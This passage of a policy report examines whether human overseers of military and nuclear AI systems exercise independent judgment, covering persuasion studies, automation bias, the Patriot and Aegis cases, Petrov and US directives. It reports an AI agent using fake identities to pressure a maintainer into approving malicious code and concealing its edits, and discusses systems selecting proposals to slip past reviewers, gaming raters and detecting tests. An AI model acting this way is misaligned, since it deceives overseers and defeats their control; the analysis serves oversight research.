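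People may also be easier to influence on some subjects than others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests in which models were explicitly told to manipulate people about public policy, finance or health. On a ratio scale where 1 means no effect, the effect on strengthening beliefs was 4.8 in finance, 1.5 in public policy and 1.0 in health. Finance was also the only subject with a clear effect on what people did with their money. Success in one subject is therefore weak evidence that a system could sway overseers in another.

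*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral assistant or one of two manipulative assistants with hidden aims. The manipulative assistants shifted people's preferences significantly, but the decisions were hypothetical. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites a DeepMind test of whether models could sway decisions undetected, but it doesn't make clear whether the people were real or simulated, so the test is also weak evidence about real overseers.

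### From opinions to approvals

Changing a volunteer's opinion of a policy, or getting them to give up part of a £1 bonus, is much easier than talking an officer into ending a missile alert. The volunteers were chatting with a stranger, and nobody would hold them responsible if they were wrong. The officer has training, standing orders and a telephone, and will have to answer for the result.

There is good reason not to apply the figures from political persuasion experiments to overseers. A 13-point change in agreement with a policy does not mean that an overseer would approve 13 percent more unsafe proposals. The experiments also measured how far people moved towards an assigned position, whether or not it was right. Persuasion that worked only for safe proposals would make approval a better sign of safety. To measure the danger, researchers would have to let a system argue for both safe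 and unsafe proposals to working overseers, and compare how often the overseers approved each kind.

The objection is a weaker reason to think that persuasion doesn't matter at all. The effects in the experiments faded over months, but an officer may approve a recommendation within minutes of reading it. If the action is irreversible, it won't help if the officer has second thoughts a week later.

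Small effects can also matter when a decision is close. Suppose an officer reviews 100 unsafe proposals, and the officer's confidence that each one is safe is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If the officer approves anything above 90 percent, about 10 will pass. Persuasion that adds 5 points each time raises this to about 15. If the system can predict which proposals would otherwise fall between 85 and 90 percent, and submits only those, all of them will pass.

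Expertise may not help as much as the objection assumes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This gives little reason to think that knowledge makes people immune to the AI's advantage, though it doesn't show how well experts resist persuasion in general. The advantage came mainly from how much information the AI could supply, and supplying information is the purpose of a decision-support system.

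The officer's authority alone is also weak protection, because persuasion changes how the officer wants to use it. Other sources of information are probably more useful. An officer who hears a clever argument that the danger has passed is unlikely to keep believing it after speaking to field station staff who can see the danger, but this check fails if the argument has convinced the officer that there is no need to call.

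### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent working on a hacking exercise tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The code needed approval from a maintainer, a real person with the authority to refuse it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities, which it used to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

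The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise by legitimate means. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent believed the people it was dealing with were real. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models.

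The refusal is direct evidence for the objection, because a capable system tried and failed to manipulate someone who knew the work and had the authority to stop it. But one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse, and approvals obtained by more skilful manipulation would be less likely to be discovered. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance". Sean Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the case led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgment.

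The maintainer also had two advantages over the duty officer. The maintainer could inspect the proposed code and so did not have to rely on the agent's description of it. A maintainer who is unsure can usually leave a change out until they know more, whereas an officer who delays a genuine warning may leave people in danger.

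## Over-reliance: judgment that weakens without deception

Some overseers approve things they could have checked but didn't, even when nobody is trying to fool them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. An officer makes an error of commission by ending an alert because the system wrongly recommends it, and an error of omission by overlooking a danger because the system didn't flag it.

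We can blame automation bias for a mistake only if we know that the person would have done better alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure, proposed by Kate Goddard and colleagues, that counts only cases where someone first judges correctly, then sees the machine's wrong answer and switches to it. Several other problems can produce an approval that looks just as careless.

| Cause | What happens at the warning centre | What would have prevented the mistake |
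|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The officer could check the recommendation but trusts it instead | Less trust in the system |
| Fatigue | At the end of a night shift, the officer reads a report without taking it in | Rest |
| Time pressure | The officer knows which report to open but has to decide before reading it | More time or more staff |
| Loss of skill | The officer opens the right report but can no longer interpret it | Regular practice without the system |
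| Diffused responsibility | The officer and the supervisor each assume that the other has checked | Giving one of them the job of checking |

When AI agents keep asking for permission, users develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue and stop attending to what they approve. Requiring more approvals can therefore make each one a less reliable check.

### Errors that nobody chose

Writers on military AI mostly discuss failures like these. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) sees more danger in how people use the technology, above all in automation bias, than in the technology itself, and so rejects a common belief about where the main risks lie. This emphasis makes sense for armed forces because over-reliance has already contributed to deaths, investigators can question the operators afterwards, and commanders can change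 training and staffing.

Over-reliance differs from deception in the source of the machine's errors. A radar system may mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile because of interference or a crowded sky. A careless operator lets such errors through but does not affect which errors occur. If tests show that operators catch 80 percent of them, operators will probably catch about the same share in service under similar conditions. This inference does not hold for a system that chooses its proposals by how likely the operator is to approve them.

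### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then saw an answer from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could switch to it.

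People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more come closer to the right level of trust. But they counted switches to right and wrong answers alike, so the 25 percent figure doesn't measure automation bias. Participants also, sensibly, switched more often when the picture was harder and less often if they had done well in practice.

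In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and they analyzed wrong advice separately. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and age, they found that on the easier pictures, which showed enough for a correct answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

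Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets had chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the design could not detect errors of omission.

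Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as excessive distrust. This figure is doubtful because the number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. In many of these "rejections", the participant probably already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The cadets switched almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it described testing as still under way (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. A record of testing is normally a good reason to trust a system, as long as the record doesn't come from the system itself.

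Effort and incentives also affect over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing their real work. A duty officer may therefore do better than the typical study participant. But expertise doesn't always prevent errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time even though they had the information to avoid them.

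People also tend to check less when a system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which participants made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A more accurate system can still let fewer bad recommendations through, even if its overseers miss a larger share of them. Suppose one system is wrong once in 10 recommendations and its overseers miss 20 percent of the errors, while another is wrong once in 1,000 and its overseers miss 80 percent. Uncaught errors then make up 2 percent of the first system's recommendations and 0.08 percent of the second's. For ordinary errors, relying heavily on a very accurate system can therefore be reasonable. It is harder to justify if the few remaining errors are the most harmful ones, or if the system's accuracy depends on whether it predicts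 that someone will check.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, although a person can stop them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and operators learned to react fast and trust the system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval to fire, and a person approved the mistaken shot.

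*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the F-18 was shot down despite an extra human check. After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the units were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the missile, the interceptor found the F-18. The officer had either forgotten or never known what the order would do.

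Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the Army had neglected its crews' skill. After the Gulf War of 1991, it cut their training and used less experienced people, although supervising an automated system can demand more knowledge than operating a manual one. Operators need that knowledge mainly in unusual situations, which they rarely get to practise. As a machine does more of the work, people become less prepared to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

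After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's identifications. But it did not substantially lengthen their training, and Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he saw the training and the tests himself. His account shows that poorly prepared crews fail, but it doesn't measure how fast a good operator loses skill. The World Economic Forum's article raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the judgment that comes from drafting them, but it doesn't measure this loss either.

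The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying aircraft. Aegis crews were warned in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. An Aegis engagement involves several qualified sailors, who can identify a radar track manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

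Organisations with similar machines can thus encourage too much reliance on them or too little. The comparison can't show which tendency is safer, because there were few accidents and they happened in different wars. The Navy's manual is also weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned, because it dates from three years after the disaster.

### A thousand targets in a day

In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used the AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (*War on the Rocks*) that it generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that rate, a single reviewer position staffed around the clock would have received a target about every 86 seconds.

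Kane and Chaudhry don't state how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many they rejected. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Neither number is a staffing figure for Epic Fury, but they show how much the number of reviewers can affect the time available for each target. If everyone worked 12 hours and did nothing but review, 20 people could spend about 14 person-minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while 2,000 people could spend 24 person-hours on each.

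An example with invented numbers shows how a shortage of reviewers raises the miss rate. Suppose a careful review takes five minutes and misses 5 percent of bad targets, while a quick look takes 20 seconds and misses half. With 1,000 targets a day, a single post has time for about 237 careful reviews and 763 quick looks, so it misses about 39 percent of the bad targets if they are spread at random. Four posts can review every target carefully and miss only 5 percent. If a system could predict which targets would get only a quick look and place all the bad ones among them, the single post would miss 50 percent of the bad targets. The four posts would still miss only 5 percent, as long as their reviews did not depend on a misleading account from the system.

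Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect overloaded officers to find ways to clear the backlog of AI recommendations. Officers might approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI or change its settings without permission. Bundling moves an officer from being in the loop (approving each recommendation) to something closer to being on the loop (supervising the system), even if the officer signs every bundle.

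This is a prediction, and some of the evidence for it is disputed. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, who spent 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its human commanders were willing to accept. *Stuck on Suggestions* also reports mixed findings on time pressure, whose effect may depend on the task. Still, 86 seconds seems too short for anyone to check several independent sources.

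### How careless approval could train a system

So far in this section, the overseer's carelessness has had no effect on the machine's errors. That changes if developers train a system on its overseers' approvals. The self-reinforcing decline that Mitchell and colleagues warn about would then happen in four steps:

1. An overseer who is tired or out of practice approves plans quickly, provided that the explanations are fluent.
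2. Developers treat these approvals as evidence of success.
3. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Such summaries give the next overseer less reason to stop and think.

Suppose a system can present its plans in a frank style that includes its doubts or a smooth style that leaves them out. Careful overseers approve 80 percent of the frank plans and 60 percent of the smooth ones. Careless overseers approve 70 percent of the frank plans and 95 percent of the smooth ones. If 30 percent of reviews are careless, 77 percent of frank plans are approved, compared with 70.5 percent of smooth ones. If 60 percent are careless, the rates are 74 percent for frank plans and 81 percent for smooth ones. When more than about 44 percent of reviews are careless, training on approvals rewards the system for leaving out its doubts.

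Mitchell and colleagues only argue for this loop, but there is evidence for parts of it. In the experiments described earlier, Wen and colleagues found that rewarding apparent success made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators working under time limits. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which users trusted and preferred flattering models over less flattering ones.

The last step has less support. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did not become more careless with the trained model's programs. But their experiment was short, and carelessness may take months of routine approvals to develop. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same overseers through several rounds of training and measure both their checking and the system's style.

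If the loop does operate, over-reliance can gradually become deception in the causal sense used earlier. Inattentive overseers let early errors through, and training then favours whatever those overseers approve, which produces later errors.

### Remedies when the explanation is misleading

Organisations usually respond to over-reliance with training, explanations or slower procedures. These can all help with honest mistakes, but some depend on the system's own account of its reasoning.

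| Remedy | How it helps with honest mistakes | What happens if the system's explanations mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the system's known errors | Officers know where to look | It does little against errors of an unfamiliar kind |
| Regular practice without the system | Officers can still interpret the original reports | It still helps if they read those reports |
| Explanations | They help when they make an answer quick to check | They do harm unless officers can check them against something else |
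| More time and more breaks | Officers are alert and able to check | They help only if officers use the time to consult other evidence |
| Deciding before seeing the recommendation | Officers are less likely to defer to it | It works only if they decide from other evidence |
| Planting known errors | Supervisors find out whether officers are paying attention | It shows little about errors selected to get past them |

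According to *Trusting the Tool*, even honest explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, advice from a biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation such as "station four reports no activity" is useful if the officer can ring station four to check, but otherwise it may only make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

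Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, job rotation, planted errors and later audits don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the time, so they keep working when that judgment declines. This makes them useful against fatigue and complacency, but a rested overseer who carefully reads a false summary will still be misled.

Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. At the warning centre, the officer would first have to read original reports that the system had not selected. If the officer has read only the system's summary, writing down a judgment first may just commit the officer to any mistake in it.

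## Why security policies treat human judgment as independent

Governments have promised that people will keep making the most serious military decisions. These promises usually specify who must decide, or at what stage, but not where that person's information comes from. A government could therefore technically keep its promise even if an AI system supplied nearly all the information behind the person's decision.

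### What the texts ask of people

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules on autonomous weapons. The other texts in the table concern nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes all of them. Section 1638 is part of the annual law authorising American defence spending. REAIM is a series of summits on responsible military AI, and the NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

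| Text | What people must do | What it covers | Requirements for the source of their information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons | Auditable data sources and an understandable interface, but no evidence from outside the system |
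| Section 1638 (fiscal year 2025) | Take "positive human actions" | Carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use | None in this clause |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | Keep "human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Keep "human control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | None in the nuclear passage |
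| US report to the NPT conference (May 2026) | Keep a human "in the loop" in all cases | Informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | None in the nuclear pledge |

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. The phrase doesn't appear in its rules. Once an operator has activated an autonomous weapon, the directive allows it to select and attack targets without further human approval. People can exercise their judgment earlier, when they approve the design, write the operating procedures or limit the time and area of an attack. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or prompt for more input. The directive does not define an appropriate level of judgment, so officials have to decide what level is appropriate for each weapon.

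The nuclear texts apply to different stages of a decision. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack. An officer passes the report to the President, who orders a response, and crews carry out the order. Section 1638 requires human action by the crews. The Biden–Xi statement covers the President's decision. The 2026 American report also covers "informing" the President, which is the officer's role.

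But that officer may know only what the AI system has reported. The pledge could mean that someone must check the report against other evidence, or only that someone must take part in passing it on. An officer who read an AI-written summary aloud to the President would satisfy the pledge in the second sense. Adding more people between the system and the President would help little if they all relied on the same summary, for the reason Dietrich and List gave about juries.

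### Changes in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year. The deadline was around the beginning of September, but it is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon met it. According to the White House, the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". A system can do this in the sense of waiting for approval and still mislead the person who gives it.

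The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). These terms are broad enough to cover a misaligned adviser, but in practice people can only steer or stop a system after they notice something is wrong.

Congress has considered going further on nuclear weapons. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language for the defence bill that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. AI used in targeting could shape a decision without making it, so the committee chose to restrict AI from deciding but not from advising. Congress had not agreed on a final version of the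 bill by early October.

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. An expert group there has a mandate to work out elements of a possible international agreement and to report to a review conference in late 2026. The group deals with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so even if it succeeded completely, the agreement would probably not cover software that recommends a target to a person.

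The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, along with India and Pakistan, have all made some statement in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association calls this a broad but loose consensus. As of July 2026, it found no agreed definitions or limits on how AI may assist nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice.

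### Assumption or omission

None of the five texts states that a person's judgment is independent of the system, but a text may still rely on that independence. One way to test this is to ask whether the rule would still achieve its purpose if the operator always accepted what the system reports.

Requiring a human decision would still make somebody responsible, even if that person were deceived. A President who orders a nuclear strike on false information is still the person who ordered it. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would also still prevent a computer from launching a missile through a simple malfunction, but they would do much less to stop a system that produced a convincing false report of an attack.

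Directive 3000.09 relies more heavily on the operator because of how it categorizes weapons. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. A weapon that finds, tracks and identifies potential targets and points them out to the operator can still count as semi-autonomous if the operator decides which ones to attack.

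Suppose two weapons use the same targeting software, and 2 percent of the software's picks are wrong. The first weapon attacks every target the software picks. The second shows each pick to an operator, who must press a button before it attacks. If the operator catches half of the errors, 1 percent of the second weapon's attacks will be on wrong targets. If the operator accepts every pick, the figure will be 2 percent for both weapons, but only the first needs senior review.

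As a safety rule, this exemption makes sense only if the operator adds something to the software's judgment. But its aim may instead be to identify who chose the target, so it doesn't prove that the drafters assumed independence. Exempt weapons also still need testing, legal review and trained operators.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the most direct accusation in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They argue that decision-support systems have received little scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that they preserve human judgment by shaping the use of force rather than carrying it out. In their view, the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

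In one example, AI agents help a military analyst choose targets. The agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, then rank possible targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area, and the system offers a bomb with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of the harm. The analyst, a commander and a military lawyer can then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the risk to civilians. The system has not fired a weapon, but it has supplied the information they use to judge both risks.

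Rosen and Anderson-Samways are right that Directive 3000.09 leaves out this kind of stand-alone system, though it does cover software that recommends targets when that software is part of a weapon. They infer that officials held the presumption they criticise, but give no evidence of it, such as a statement from someone who helped to draft the policy.

One of their remedies, having operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, may even depend on the same presumption. This would help with careless approval, but not if everything in the file came from the system.

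### Possible explanations

Responsibility is the best-documented reason for insisting on a human decision. Directive 3000.09 incorporates the Department of Defense's AI principles, one of which is that personnel will remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. China wants people to take "ultimate responsibility", and Russia considers the human decision-maker responsible for using force. Military law already holds commanders responsible for decisions based on other people's reports. This suggests that drafters who wanted to settle responsibility had little need to specify where the reports came from. But responsibility can't fully explain Directive 3000.09, because one of its stated purposes is to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks.

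The directive lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, decoys, and situations that nobody anticipated. An AI system that learned the wrong objective in training isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive. The general definition of a failure includes any inability of a system to perform as intended, which is wide enough to cover misalignment. The documents show that the drafters concentrated on malfunction and enemy action. This doesn't prove that they overlooked a misaligned adviser, because they may have thought the general wording was enough.

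The definition of an "unintended engagement" fits badly when an AI adviser can deceive its operator. The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose a system convinces an operator that a bus is a missile launcher, and the operator selects it. In one sense the engagement was intended, because the operator meant to hit that vehicle. A lawyer could reply that the operator meant to hit a launcher, not a bus. The definition works well for a weapon that strays from its orders, because the operator's intention is a fixed standard for judging the weapon, but it works less well when the system has changed that intention.

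The Pentagon is aware of misalignment and has decided, in writing, to accept some risk in exchange for speed. Its AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The sentence doesn't show whether officials were thinking of AI systems misleading their overseers, or how large they thought the risk was.

Another explanation is that the Pentagon organises its rules around weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes everything else. More recent plans have the same emphasis. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September 2026 that starts work towards a military command for autonomous warfare. Why advice received less attention can only be inferred. A weapon that chooses its own targets is an obvious new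 danger, whereas staff officers have always given commanders ranked lists and recommendations, so officials may have seen software that did the same as a faster way of doing existing staff work.

The most plausible explanation for the international texts is that governments find a short promise easier to agree on. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia supported human control over weapons but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. A rule about the independence of an overseer's evidence would need more new terms and would involve warning systems that every nuclear state keeps secret. The wording fits this explanation too. The United States, Britain and France promised human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, while Biden's joint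 statement with Xi mentions only the decision itself. This is an inference, though, and the negotiators may have had other reasons.

History may also explain this treatment, though that explanation is entirely inferred. For most of the history of automated warning, a machine's errors were unrelated to the person who read its output. The operator's training and common sense were therefore a separate check, even if the machine supplied all the data. A rule that simply put a person in charge provided most of the benefit of that check.

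These explanations are compatible, but none covers all five texts. The directive's scope and its list of failures explain much about the directive, but not why the nuclear pledges are equally brief. The difficulty of reaching international agreement cannot explain an internal Pentagon rule.

### What Petrov knew

The historical explanation fits the most famous case of a person overruling a warning system. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

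Petrov explained his reasons in interviews many years later, so hindsight may have affected his account. Some of what he knew came from outside the warning system, but less than people often assume.

| What Petrov knew | Where it came from | Would it help against a system that could predict him? |
|---|---|---|
| An American first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles | His training, compared with the system's own count | No, because the system could report the number he expected |
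| The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it | His technical knowledge of the system | Yes, unless the system first earned his trust |
| Other operators at the centre reported no missiles | His colleagues, although they may have depended on the same satellites | Only if the system couldn't affect their readings |
| Ground radar showed no missiles | Separate sensors, but only some minutes later | Yes, if he could wait |
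| Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month | The news | No, because it made an attack seem more likely |

Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, depended on a count from the warning system itself. Suppose an officer at first thinks a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely. Suppose also that only one in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. By Bayes' rule, a count of five then lowers the chance of a real attack from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

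Petrov's training helped him recognise the false alarm because its cause, sunlight on clouds, did not depend on what an officer would find plausible. A system that could predict his judgment and acted to convince him would report hundreds of missiles, so its false alarms would look just like real attacks. The number of missiles reported would then leave the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent. Petrov's training, though just as good, would no longer have given him a way to recognise the error.

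The Soviet Union didn't place Petrov there to use this kind of independent judgment either. He told the BBC in 2013 that his instructions were to base his report on the computer's readings, whatever the other operators told him. The procedure included a human but required him to defer to the machine. His refusal supports the case for human judgment, but it doesn't show that a person's presence guarantees it.

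Petrov's decision also involved some luck. He later put his odds of being right at about fifty-fifty, and another officer might have passed the warning on. He couldn't have launched a missile himself, and if he had reported an attack, the Soviet leadership might still have waited for radar confirmation. One case can't show how often duty officers get such decisions right, and we are more likely to hear about a false alarm when someone stops it dramatically.

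### The safeguards beside human judgment

Military planners could fairly object that nobody expected an operator's judgment to make weapons safe on its own. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense also requires:

- realistic testing against opponents who adapt, including analysis of unexpected behaviour;
- new tests after changes to the software, to check that critical safety features still work;
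- monitoring of changes in the environment, the data and the way people use the system;
- training in what the system can and can't do;
- the ability to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Before the armed forces field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct such behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

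These requirements answer much of the criticism. Testers can compare a weapon's behaviour with facts they have established themselves, which gives them an independence that the operator may lack in combat. If tests remove most of a system's faults, the operator has fewer to catch. The nuclear pledges are also short public statements, and governments may have detailed secret procedures behind them. A single sentence in a diplomatic text is not enough to conclude that a nuclear state has no separate sensors.

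The objection is weaker for decision-support software, because the directive's testing rules don't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon. Other Pentagon policies may require some testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention a standard framework for assessing AI models that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence authorisation act. But they argue that commercial models used in military advice may not have been tested enough for security and reliability.

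Testing also depends on the system behaving in tests as it will in use. This is why *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, treats misalignment as a different problem from unreliability. An unreliable system usually improves as it becomes more capable, but greater capability may only make a system that has learned the wrong objective better at pursuing it. A misaligned system may also look perfect during development, because the wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour there. Its errors can reinforce one another because they all serve the same objective, whereas an unreliable system may make a mistake and then correct it.

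CNAS illustrates the problem with an experiment in which people trained a robot arm to grasp objects by rating what they saw through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This is a simple real version of the vault problem, and it happened without the arm being aware of the people or of deception. More testing through the same camera would only have confirmed the apparent success.

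Models before Astra had also shown signs of recognizing that they were being tested. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed these signs in over 80 percent of cases on some alignment tests, up from less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When its developer, Anthropic, suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

CNAS recommends exercises that assume the model is working against its operators. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, would have the same access as the model, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and look for ways to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. CNAS also advises agencies to buy models from at least two independent developers, because one model can check another reliably only if it is independent and about equally capable.

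The CNAS paper gives much less attention to whether the human overseers are independent. It mentions human oversight mainly as one of the restrictions that organisations already place on AI, along with limited access to data and no authority to carry out plans. CNAS expects these restrictions to loosen as systems become more useful. But a system that advises on plans can influence which ones go ahead even if the restrictions don't loosen. CNAS's reasoning about two models applies equally to a model and its overseer, though the paper doesn't extend it to that case.

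### What practitioners expect of human control

People who work on national security do not seem to take human control for granted. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026, 87 percent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Some of the most relevant results concern red lines (things AI should never do) and the chance of losing control.

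| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Must a human make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said yes |
| Should AI be kept from autonomously controlling nuclear command, control and communications? | 89% agreed |
| Should governments ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation? | 56% supported a ban |
| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75% |
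| Could operators detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour? | 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible |

The survey doesn't represent all national security officials. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. All the participants were based in the United States. Their answers about losing control varied widely, so the median of 33 percent is not a consensus forecast.

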